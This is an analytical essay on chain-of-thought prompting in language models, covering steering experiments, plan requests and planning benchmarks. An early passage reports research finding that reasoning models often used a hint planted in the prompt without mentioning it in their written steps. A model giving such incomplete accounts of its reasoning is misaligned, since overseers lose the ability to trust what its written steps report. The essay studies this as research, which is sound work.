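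A model can write accurate steps that it doesn't need. For example, it may be able to compute 72 − 27 in a single pass and still write out the subtraction correctly, in which case deleting that line wouldn't change the answer. A model can also need written steps that don't fully explain its answer, as in Levy's comparison with a whiteboard. GPT-4 needed the letters it had decoded, but when it turned incorrect letters into a common word, its written steps didn't show that it had produced the word because it was common.

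Brauer and colleagues cite a more direct test of truthfulness, in which Yanda Chen and others put hints about the answer into prompts. Reasoning models often used a hint without mentioning it, and in some settings they mentioned it less than 20 per cent of the time. Erasing or shuffling the written steps could not have revealed this, because the steps left out the hint.

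## Experiments that trigger reasoning without the prompt

If a step-by-step prompt only selects a method the model already has, researchers should be able to trigger the same behaviour without the prompt, such as by forcing the answer to begin with a different word or by changing values inside the network. Several such interventions work, so the prompt is only one of several triggers, though it may work through a different internal route from the others.

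### Starting the answer with a different word

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, changed only how the software chooses the first token of the answer. They started an answer with each of the ten most probable first tokens and continued with greedy decoding, which gave ten answers per question. The prompt contained only the question and the labels "Q:" and "A:".

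In one problem, a glass costs $5, every second glass costs 60 per cent of that, and the question is how much 16 glasses cost. The most probable reply from Google's PaLM-2 Large was "$60.00", which is wrong. Starting from the tenth most probable first token, the model wrote "We can calculate", worked through the discount and reached the right answer, $64.

To pick one of the ten replies without knowing the right answer, Wang and Zhou measured the model's confidence in each final answer:

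Δ = average over the answer's tokens of (p₁ − p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at that point. Δ was 0.029 for the $60 reply and 0.994 for the $64 reply. For the first 100 GSM8K questions, 88 per cent of the most confident replies contained written steps. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on the full GSM8K test.

| Method | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
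| Greedy decoding | 9.9 | 34.8 |
| Most common answer in ten random samples | 12.9 | 40.6 |
| Most confident of ten replies with different first tokens | 25.1 | 63.2 |
| Step-by-step request, greedy decoding | 17.5 | 75.1 |
| Step-by-step request and most confident of ten replies | 40.2 | 78.6 |

These models had not been trained to follow instructions, so such training can't explain why they wrote steps, though it might explain why current models do so unasked. The comparison with greedy decoding somewhat favors the new method, because it gets ten attempts. But the results from random samples show that extra attempts alone achieved little.

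The method worked less well on artificial tasks with more steps. When PaLM-2 had to track a coin through two possible flips, accuracy rose from 70 to 94 per cent, but with four flips it rose only from 48 to 55 per cent, close to chance. On nested arithmetic, the model tended to calculate from left to right, ignoring the order of operations. Wang and Zhou conclude that worked examples do some "teaching" on such tasks, so examples probably do more than locate a task the model already knows.

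*GCoT-Decoding* (2026) extends the method to questions with free-form answers. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) developed a different method that favours replies with a high overall probability. Suppose one first token leads to a single reply with probability 0.4, and another leads to three replies with probability 0.2 each. Greedy decoding picks the second token, because its total is 0.6. If we square each reply's probability, the first token gets 0.16 and the second gets 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, so the first token is ahead.

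No software can list every possible reply, so Karan and Du use an approximation. They repeatedly choose a random point in a draft, have the model rewrite everything after it, and keep or reject the new version according to the probability the model assigns it. They report that this method, which requires no additional training, nearly matched reinforcement learning on tests of mathematics, programming and science.

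The method helped less in a later test on other models. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that it raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500 from 71.1 to 73.5 per cent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4 per cent. The method did not consistently help on the harder AIME competition problems. Better sampling can uncover some reasoning that greedy decoding misses, but how much it uncovers depends on the model and the problems.

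### Raising one feature at the first token

*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* describes a more direct intervention, in which the researchers changed a model's activations. At any layer, the activations for a token form a list of thousands of numbers, and most of these numbers have no clear meaning by themselves. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that translates this list into a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero, and then translates it back:

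z = φ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here h is the original list, z is the long one and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. The autoencoder learns the numbers in W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂, and φ is a function that helps keep most entries of z at zero. Training favours an accurate reconstruction that uses few non-zero entries. Researchers call each entry of z a feature and hope that each one stands for something recognisable.

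To find features related to reasoning, the researchers gave each model 1,000 GSM8K training questions with two prompts, one asking for the answer "directly without explanations" and the other for steps. They recorded the features as the model produced its first token, averaged them for each prompt, and listed the features whose averages differed most. They then raised these features one at a time and kept those that improved the answers.

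In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers chose a single feature. With the direct prompt in place, they raised it by 15 times its average size, converted the change back into activations, and added it to the model's own activations only while the model produced its first token. The larger Llama also needed only one feature, while the Gemma model needed ten. The table shows accuracy on the GSM8K test questions, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

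| Model | Direct prompt (%) | Direct prompt, features raised (%) | Step-by-step prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 (17) | 73.3 (83) | 79.3 (234) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7 (12) | 88.8 (53) | 96.1 (268) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2 (5) | 70.9 (101) | 92.7 (181) |

In the smaller Llama, one change at one token raised accuracy by 48.8 points, compared with 54.8 for the step-by-step prompt, even though the model was still being asked for only the answer. Raising random features from the same layer gave an average accuracy of only 26.1 per cent.

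The intervention seems to work by changing how the reply begins. In one example from Llama-3.1-8B, the most probable first tokens were normally answer-like, such as "$" and "16". With the feature raised, the most probable first token was "Let", which often opens an explanation. Raising the feature even slightly later had much less effect. This resembles Wang and Zhou's result, except that this intervention changed the first token from inside the network.

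The steered model wrote 83 tokens on average instead of 17, enough for a short worked solution, so it did not reason silently. The results are therefore evidence that a model can start writing steps without being asked, but not that it can solve the problems without writing them. They also suggest that much of the usual 234-token reply is unnecessary on these problems, though the shorter replies were 6 points less accurate.

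It is less clear that the step-by-step prompt itself works through this feature. Over 200 questions, the type of prompt had a correlation of only 0.14 with the feature's peak value early in the reply, and so accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation. Raising the feature is enough to trigger written steps, but the prompt probably acts through other features as well.

### Suppressed features and replies cut short

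The researchers also tested whether a model needs such features when the prompt does ask for steps. They subtracted the contribution of 25 features from Qwen3-4B's activations while it read the prompt and while it wrote the reply. Its accuracy fell from 61.1 to 12.1 per cent on GSM8K and from 98.8 to 62.8 per cent on a set of logic problems. The replies stayed long, so length alone did not produce correct answers.

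Part of the drop on GSM8K may have a simpler cause, which is clearest in the results for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer choices each.

| Model | Direct prompt (%) | Step-by-step prompt (%) | Tokens with step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.7 | 20.7 | 423 ± 98 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41.9 | 19.7 | 495 ± 41 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.7 | 15.6 | 508 ± 18 |
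| Qwen3-4B | 32.8 | 18.8 | 510 ± 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 34.3 | 42.9 | 3,573 |

The low GPQA scores in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* are poor evidence that writing steps doesn't help with science questions. The paper attributes the scores to the questions, which it says depend little on multi-step reasoning, but four of the models scored below the 25 per cent expected from guessing when they wrote steps. Their replies averaged 510 tokens with a standard deviation of 12, as one would expect if the software stopped nearly every reply at 512. The paper doesn't state a limit for these runs, but a reply that stops before it reaches an answer counts as wrong. The one model that wrote thousands of tokens gained 8.6 points from the step-by-step prompt.

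A limit of this kind could also affect the GSM8K results for Qwen3-4B, whose step-by-step replies averaged 421 tokens. Suppressing the features raised the average to 479, so the limit may have cut off more replies before the answer. The results on the logic problems are less likely to have this problem, because many of those replies were clearly longer than 512 tokens and suppression shortened the average. Subtracting 25 features at every token could also damage a model in ways unrelated to reasoning. Suppressing 25 random features equally strongly would help to rule this out.

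### What such a feature represents

A feature that triggers reasoning could represent a word or phrase that often comes before an explanation, rather than reasoning itself. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility on features that were much more active in reasoning text than in ordinary web text.

The researchers first inserted a few words that strongly activated a feature into web text that contained no reasoning. Between 45 and 90 per cent of the features responded, depending on the model, layer and dataset. For 248 of the remaining features, they had Gemini 3 Pro write non-reasoning text that activated the feature, and paraphrase real reasoning so that the feature did not activate. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or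 "I need to figure out". Increasing the activation of three of the original features in Gemma-3-12B did not improve its accuracy on AIME or GPQA, and usually lowered it.

The feature in Llama-3.1-8B did somewhat better on a similar check. When the researchers asked the model to restate the problem using words such as "First" and "Therefore" but without calculating anything, the feature was even less active than with the direct prompt, so it doesn't simply detect those words. But it could still represent something like the start of an explanation, which would fit the shift to "Let". That would be enough to explain the rise in accuracy, much as the opening word "First," was enough to raise accuracy in Kojima's comparison.

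Ma and colleagues also selected their features differently, by comparing two kinds of text rather than by testing which features improved direct answers. Their results don't contradict the gains on GSM8K, but they are a good reason not to call the feature a "reasoning mechanism".

### What training adds

Similar experiments bear on a larger dispute about reasoning models. Developers usually make these models by taking a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and training it further to produce long chains of thought. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) argue that the base model can already carry out each kind of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, and that further training mainly teaches it when to use each one.

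To test this, they used small sparse autoencoders to sort a reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories. For each category, they found a change in the base model's activations that made it write that kind of sentence. They then had the base model answer questions while the reasoning model processed the same text. Where the two models predicted different next tokens, they used the autoencoder to identify the category the reasoning model was using and applied the matching change to the base model.

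They measured how much of the gap between the two models this closed:

share recovered = (steered base model − base model) / (reasoning model − base model)

On GSM8K, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model got 69.5 per cent of the answers right, the steered base model 95.5 per cent and the reasoning model 97.2 per cent. Steering therefore recovered about 94 per cent of the gap between the base and reasoning models. For four models trained with reinforcement learning, it recovered an average of about 76 per cent of the gap over three mathematics tests, and the researchers steered only 5 to 12 per cent of the tokens. Random changes of the same size made the base model worse.

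The average was only 11 per cent for four distilled models, which had learned by imitating the written reasoning of a stronger model. Venhoff and colleagues infer that distillation teaches new kinds of reasoning step, though they acknowledge that their method may have failed to find the right changes. The claim in their title therefore fits reinforcement learning better than training in general. Even with reinforcement learning, the reasoning model was involved at every token, so it may have contributed more than timing.

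A common reply is that prompting alone never elicited long reasoning. "Let's think step by step" got short worked solutions from GPT-3, but not the searches of current reasoning models, which can try different approaches over tens of thousands of tokens and use each failure to rule out similar ones. Developers had to train models further to get these searches reliably, even if base models could already write each individual step.

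Two studies from October 2026 tested how far a short opening can replace that training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that starting a base model's reply with a suitable phrase recovered most of the accuracy gain from reinforcement learning, even with the same token budget. For one model, Olmo, the phrase had about the same effect as 100 training steps.

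Zhang and colleagues found a smaller effect on 120 AIME problems. Every prompt already asked the model to reason step by step, so they measured what training or an intervention adds to the effect of that request.

| Condition (Qwen3-4B) | Problems solved per attempt (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 |
| Base model, reply begins with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| Base model, "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5 |
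| Base model, with the trained model's preferred token wherever the two disagree | 18.4 |
| Model trained with reinforcement learning | 19.3 |

Starting the reply with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, recovered about a third of the gain. The exact share is uncertain, because "Alright, I" reached only 11.6 per cent and the base model's score varied by about 2 points between runs. Borrowing the trained model's choices throughout the reply recovered 90 per cent of the gain, although the borrowed tokens made up only 4 per cent of the text. Most of these tokens were ordinary words, and only a few were signals such as "Wait". Inserting "Wait" by rule more than halved accuracy, because the rule applied whether or not the solution needed checking at that point.

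With 256 attempts at each of these problems, however, the base model solved 61.6 per cent at least once, practically the same as the trained model's 61.4 per cent. This supports the view that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. But a user who gets one answer benefits from that reliability, and neither the request for steps nor the opening word produced most of it.

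### Choosing to write steps and getting them right

A trigger changes p(r | x, s), the probability of each chain in the formula for answers reached through steps. Adding the step-by-step phrase, choosing a different first token and increasing a feature's activation can all shift that probability from bare answers towards worked solutions. This is good evidence that, at least for school mathematics, a step-by-step prompt selects a way of responding that the model already has.

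The answer still depends on the steps the model then writes. In Llama-3.1-8B, the feature's strength had almost no correlation with whether the answer was correct. Strengthening the feature added less than 5 points on GSM8K when the model already had a step-by-step prompt, compared with almost 49 when it had a direct-answer prompt.

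## Whether asking for a plan changes the problem

A request for a plan is different from a planning problem. The instruction "Make a plan, then carry it out" can be added to any question, including one whose answer is a single number. In a planning problem, the answer is a sequence of actions, such as the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another. A model can fail at planning problems and still benefit from a plan request on school arithmetic, so evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

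### Asking GPT-3 for a plan

Wang and colleagues tested their Plan-and-Solve prompts on six sets of arithmetic problems, using text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Prompt | GSM8K | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step request | 56.4 | 70.4 |
| Plan request | 58.2 | 72.9 |
| Plan request with detailed instructions | 59.3 | 76.7 |
| Worked examples | 58.4 | 77.6 |

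Asking for a plan raised the average by 2.5 points over asking for steps. On GSM8K the gain was 1.8 points, or about 24 of the 1,319 problems. The detailed prompt raised scores more, but some of its advice, such as to calculate carefully, is unrelated to planning. Wang and colleagues also tried several versions of the detailed prompt and, for at least two of the tests, used the best result in their main comparison, which slightly overstates the method's benefit.

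Small changes in wording mattered about as much as the plan did. With a prompt to extract the variables and then solve the problem step by step, but no mention of a plan, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 50.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the missing plan. But if one extra instruction can lower accuracy by 6 points, a gain of 1.8 is weak evidence that planning helps.

The paper's error counts are more informative. In a sample of 100 GSM8K problems, the step-by-step request led to 46 wrong answers, the plan request to 43 and the more detailed plan request to 39. Errors from missing steps fell from 12 with the step-by-step request to 10 and 7 with the two plan requests. Errors from misunderstanding the problem barely changed, at 27, 26 and 27, even though both plan requests begin by telling the model to understand the problem. On these problems, asking for a plan made the written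 steps slightly more complete but did not noticeably change how the model read the question.

### Putting subquestions to the model one at a time

Least-to-most prompting goes further, because it changes the question the model has to answer in each call. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) first used worked examples to prompt the model to split a problem into subquestions. They then asked the subquestions in order, adding each answer to the next prompt. For the problem about free train seats, the model would first calculate how many seats the train has. Its answer, 72, would then appear in the prompt for the number of free seats.

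In one test, the model must give the last letters of a list of words, so "think, machine, learning" gives "keg". With least-to-most prompting, the model first finds "ke" for the first two words, then adds the "g". In another test, SCAN, the model must give the actions that match a command such as "look thrice after jump". The table compares the method with ordinary worked examples on code-davinci-002, another GPT-3 model.

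| Test | Worked examples (%) | Least-to-most (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Last letters, 4 words | 84.2 | 94.0 |
| Last letters, 12 words | 31.8 | 74.0 |
| SCAN, long action sequences | 16.2 | 99.7 |
| GSM8K, all problems | 60.9 | 62.4 |
| GSM8K, two steps | 76.7 | 74.5 |
| GSM8K, five or more steps | 39.1 | 45.2 |

On SCAN, both prompts contained the same 14 examples of how to translate commands. Least-to-most prompting added eight examples of how to break a long command into short ones, and accuracy rose by more than 80 points. Writing those eight examples required a person to work out how the artificial language builds long commands from short ones, which is most of what makes SCAN hard.

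School word problems have no such fixed recipe. For GSM8K, Zhou and colleagues used a single example, and the model wrote its subquestions and their answers in one reply, much as it would if asked for a plan. The gain was 1.5 points, close to the 1.8 that Wang and colleagues found. Yet Zhou and colleagues report that when a person wrote the subquestions, the model could solve almost every problem it had previously failed. They find this unsurprising because people who know how to break a problem into easy parts have essentially solved it.

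### Plan requests on reasoning models

Both studies used models from before developers began training models to reason at length. In *Focused Chain-of-Thought*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) tried Wang's prompt on four Qwen3 reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They also tested their own method, in which GPT-5 mini lists the facts in a question and the reasoning model sees only that list and the quantity to find. Each model had five attempts at each problem, which counted as solved if any attempt was right. GSM-Hard is a version of GSM8K with unusual numbers.

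| Model and prompt | GSM-Hard (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Tokens on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, step-by-step request | 71.9 | 99.4 | 4,931 |
| Qwen3-14B, plan request | 72.9 | 99.4 | 4,697 |
| Qwen3-14B, list of facts | 77.0 | 98.6 | 2,437 |
| Qwen3-32B, step-by-step request | 70.1 | 99.0 | 4,384 |
| Qwen3-32B, plan request | 71.0 | 99.0 | 4,397 |
| Qwen3-32B, list of facts | 77.0 | 99.0 | 2,309 |

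The plan request made no noticeable difference to accuracy or length. The MATH-500 scores leave no room for improvement, and counting the best of five attempts can hide a change in reliability. But GSM-Hard left plenty of room, and the plan request raised none of the four models' scores by more than 1.1 points. Qwen3-32B is much smaller than the leading commercial models, which may respond differently, though there is even less reason to expect them to need the instruction.

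The list of facts changed which question the model answered. In one GSM-Hard problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she eats three, and she bakes muffins with 4,933,828. Given the original text, Qwen3-14B treated the last number as a typing error, replaced it with 4.933828 and answered $16.13. Given the list and an instruction to use only the facts in it, the model kept the number and answered −9,867,630, which is what the arithmetic gives. Struppek and colleagues traced most of the improvement on GSM-Hard to problems like this one. They also found a few cases in which the list led to a wrong answer because it left out a detail, such as an instruction to answer in per cent.

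### The case that planning alters the problem

A plan request changes what the model has to write first. After "Let's think step by step", the sentence "There are 4 × 18 = 72 seats" is a natural opening. After a plan request, the model has to describe the calculation before doing it, and everything it writes later depends on that description. In the notation used for answers reached through steps, with q for the words that request a plan and π for one possible plan,

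p(a | x, q) = Σ_π p(π | x, q) · Σ_r p(r | x, q, π) · p(a | x, q, π, r)

The later probabilities, for the working r and the answer a, both depend on the plan. *iCLP* (2025), a paper on training models to plan, similarly describes each reasoning step as a draw that depends on the question, the earlier steps and the plan. A bad plan could therefore cause errors in working that would otherwise have been sound.

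Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Why Prompt Design Matters and Works*, explain why the choice of steps matters so much. While a model works on a problem, its activations hold far more information than it can write down in one step, and later steps can build only on what it wrote. The prompt helps to determine what that is. If the activations held n pieces of information and a step could record s of them, the number of possible selections would be

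C(n, s) = n! / (s! (n − s)!)

With ten items and room to record two, there are 45 possible pairs. This count is a loose estimate, since activations don't divide neatly into separate items and a trained model doesn't choose among them at random. Zhang and colleagues' chess example is clearer. A model that records the whole board after each move can work out the next position from the last one. But if it records only the number of pieces, it has to reconstruct the board from the full list of moves every time, and a single pass may not have enough depth to do that.

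They tested GPT-4o on six simple problems of this type, with 50 questions for each result. In one condition, the prompt spelled out a good set of steps. In another, the prompt's steps were correct and a person could have followed them, but they recorded less useful information. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Problem | No steps | "Think step by step" | Good steps specified | Poor steps specified |
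|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 58 | 94 | 100 | 42 |
| Position on a ring after a series of moves | 50 | 78 | 100 | 26 |
| Reversing a list | 48 | 80 | 96 | 38 |
| Stack manipulation | 0 | 92 | 96 | 0 |
| Average of all six | 30 | 87 | 98 | 33 |

Poor steps were hardly better than none. This is strong evidence that whether written steps help can depend on the prompt. The paper's headline figure, an improvement of over 50 per cent, is less relevant to plan requests. The good instructions added an average of 11 points over the ordinary step-by-step request, and the people who wrote them already knew how to solve the problems. A plain request for a plan leaves the steps to the model, just as "think step by step" does.

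When a prompt does contain the plan, it is hard to deny that it changes the problem. If the prompt tells the model to multiply the carriages by the seats and then subtract the passengers, the model only has to do the arithmetic. The correct answer is still 45, but a model that could not have found the method itself can now reach that answer.

### The case that it alters only the presentation

Asking only for a plan adds no facts to a problem about trains, seats and passengers, so it doesn't change the correct answer. The model has to draw its plan from the question and from what it learned in training. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that prompts that offer guidance on how to approach a problem still leave the model to rely on its own abilities, whereas a tool such as web access adds something from outside.

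The number of misunderstandings in Wang's sample did not change, which supports this view. *Knowing What to Solve Before How* (2026) also supports it. The paper notes that researchers have moved planning from prompts into training, but argues that these plans set out how to solve a problem and leave implicit what needs to be solved. It adds a separate stage before the plan to address this.

Capable models also choose an approach without being told to, which would explain why the plan request had so little effect on Qwen3. If a model would have multiplied and then subtracted anyway, stating the plan first lengthens the reply without improving the solution.

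Asking for a plan can change more than how an answer is presented. Zhang's poor steps ruined answers, so good steps must affect the computation too. A more defensible claim is that a capable model's own plan usually leads to the working it would have written without one. This depends on the model and the problem, and it was less true of GPT-3, which sometimes left steps out.

### Teaching a procedure for stacking blocks

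Critics of step-by-step prompting often cite experiments on Blocksworld, a classic planning problem that involves rearranging blocks on a table one at a time. If blocks A, B and C are on the table and the goal is to stack C on B and B on A, a correct answer is to pick up B, stack it on A, pick up C and stack it on B. Software can check whether each move is possible and whether the last one reaches the goal.

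Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness*, asked whether worked examples can teach a model a procedure for such problems. Their prompts differed in generality, and the most general was "let's think step by step". Another justified each move by describing the blocks before and after it, a format that would suit any formally described planning problem. A third showed a method that always works in Blocksworld: put all the blocks on the table, then build the required stacks. The next applied only to problems in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack. The narrowest also required the stack to be in alphabetical order.

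They compared most of these prompts on 261 of the single-stack problems. These problems take very little thought to solve, since the goal gives the order of the blocks and the model only has to stack them from the bottom up. The table shows the percentage solved with each prompt.

| Prompt | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 19.1 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| Step-by-step request | 21.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 |
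| Examples that justify each move | 15.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Examples that unstack everything and rebuild | 37.1 | 37.1 | 51.3 |
| Examples that build one stack from the table | 40.6 | 24.5 | 59.3 |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that examples help only when they closely match the problem, but their results show only that examples have to contain a usable method for the domain. The two general prompts achieved almost nothing, while the unstack-and-rebuild prompt, which covers every Blocksworld problem, came fairly close to the specialised one with both versions of GPT-4 and beat it with Claude.

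The effect of stack height is stronger evidence against the idea that the models had learned a procedure, because a person who understands how to add a third block can add a tenth in the same way. The examples showed stacks of two and three blocks, while the problems required stacks of 3 to 20. Accuracy fell steeply as the stacks grew, whichever prompt the models were given.

The researchers found a similar decline on two of three other problems that they could make longer. On one of them, simplifying nested arithmetic, they checked whether small errors were adding up. Every model tested got all 118 possible single-digit calculations right in isolation, yet GPT-4-Turbo still failed on long expressions. Stechly and colleagues infer that it had not learned the method from the examples. It may also have made mistakes in copying the expression or finding the innermost brackets, which the check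 on single calculations would not reveal. The exception was tracking a coin through a series of flips, where accuracy was perfect on problems with one to four steps and stayed at or above 90 per cent until they had 31.

These experiments used planning problems and worked examples, so they provide little evidence about whether asking for a plan helps with arithmetic. But they do limit one part of the argument that planning changes the problem. A procedure in the prompt makes a problem easier only if the model can keep following it, and the models of 2024 could not follow one for long.

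### Current models on planning problems

Reasoning models have since overcome much of this failure. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 45 new problems in each of eight planning domains for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they later extended to newer models. Their Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks and can take more than 1,000 moves. The prompt gave the rules, a checklist of common mistakes and two examples from other domains, so it included no example of how to stack blocks.

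| System | Blocksworld (of 45) | All eight domains (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 205 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 245 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planning software) | 29 | 234 |

Gemini often solved the Blocksworld problems by putting every block on the table and rebuilding from there. Stechly and colleagues had tried to teach this method with examples, but Gemini used it without being told to. It may have learned the method from descriptions of Blocksworld in its training data. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the names with random strings, Gemini still frequently recognised Blocksworld. But recognition can't explain all of its success, because in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only one to four fewer problems with the names scrambled.

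Long problems still cause errors. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro one example, followed by problems with 4 to 220 goal blocks. The model solved some problems with more than 100 goal blocks, but only about 58 per cent overall. The paper describes the successful plans as the shortest possible, but elsewhere reports that the model solved only 21 per cent of these problems optimally. When the researchers put two goal blocks in each tower, which makes the order of moves harder to work out, the model succeeded about as often but used roughly 25 to 35 per cent more moves than necessary. It seems to have switched to a cruder method when its usual one no longer suited the problem.

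Performance varies more among smaller models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that, without additional planning tools, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97 per cent and GPT-5-mini 76.6 per cent on four sets of problems from PlanBench, an older and easier test.

### One problem under three conditions

An experiment could separate the effect of a plan from the effect of asking for one. Take the problem about free train seats, or a few hundred harder ones like it, and compare an ordinary step-by-step request with three other conditions:

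- **Plan requested.** The model writes "Find the total number of seats, then subtract the occupied ones" and carries this out.
- **Plan supplied.** A person writes the plan and puts it in the prompt, and the model goes straight to the working.
- **Plan deleted.** The model writes a plan, and the experimenter removes it but leaves the request in place. The experimenter then begins the rest of the reply with "Carrying out the plan:", so that the model does not simply write another one.

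Suppose the step-by-step request leads to 70 per cent correct answers. The table gives four invented sets of results for the other conditions.

| Requested (%) | Supplied (%) | Deleted (%) | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 70 | The text of the plan produces the gain |
| 80 | 70 | 80 | The wording of the request produces it, and the plan is idle |
| 70 | 80 | 70 | The model can follow a good plan but does not write one better than its usual approach |
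| 70 | 70 | 70 | On these problems, the plan changes only the presentation |

The timing of the deletion matters because once the model has written "4 × 18 = 72 seats in all", the next step is clear from the working, and removing the plan may make no difference. Deleting the request along with the plan would be pointless. Only the text carries over from one forward pass to the next, so the model would be in the same position as one that had never planned. A useful fourth condition would supply a wrong plan, such as adding the passengers to the seats. An answer of 99 would show that the model was following that plan.

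No published study seems to have run all three conditions on the same model and questions, but two come close to testing parts of this design. In *Think First, Diffuse Fast*, St Sauver (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B plans of about 100 tokens, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written for each problem without seeing the correct answer. Llama's accuracy rose from 82.0 to 87.7 per cent on GSM8K and from 43.0 to 49.6 per cent on MATH-500. Plans from the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 raised its GSM8K score only to 84.9 per cent. The best plans also listed key numbers and likely mistakes, so the model that wrote them had probably done some of the solving.

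St Sauver's more detailed tests used LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, which starts with a blank reply and fills in many positions at once. Plans written by Sonnet raised LLaDA's GSM8K accuracy from 75.6 to 87.2 per cent, while plans LLaDA wrote for itself made no difference. Plans with the wrong strategy lowered accuracy by 16.3 points, but plans with altered numbers lowered it by only 1.1. LLaDA followed plans but could not write useful ones, which matches the third row of the table of invented results. An ordinary language model might behave differently, since it writes its reply in order. The paper's figures also need some caution, because Llama and LLaDA have the same scores as each other on one number puzzle, both with and without plans.

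Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, studied deletion in agents, which are models that act over many steps. They asked Llama-3.1-70B for a plan in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and later replayed the same actions with the plan and the request for it removed. To see how much the removal mattered, they compared the model's activations in the two versions, h_A and h_B, just before each action:

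contrast = 1 − cos(h_A, h_B)

The contrast is 0 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction. It averaged 0.453 before the first action after the plan and 0.110 before the second. The plan's influence may not have faded that fast, because the replay kept the model's recorded thoughts, which often repeated parts of the plan. In a small test of Qwen3-32B with thinking on, the contrast grew over time instead. The replay followed the original actions throughout, so it could not show whether an agent would have failed without its plan.

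In a separate test that measured success, the agent completed 56.7 per cent of its runs with its full history, but only 22.0 per cent when it kept just its instructions and the four most recent messages. It did no better when it also kept the plan, completing 20.7 per cent. The agent had probably lost something it needed more than the plan, such as the record of which rooms it had searched. Because both shortened histories lacked that record, the test cannot show what deleting only the plan would have done.
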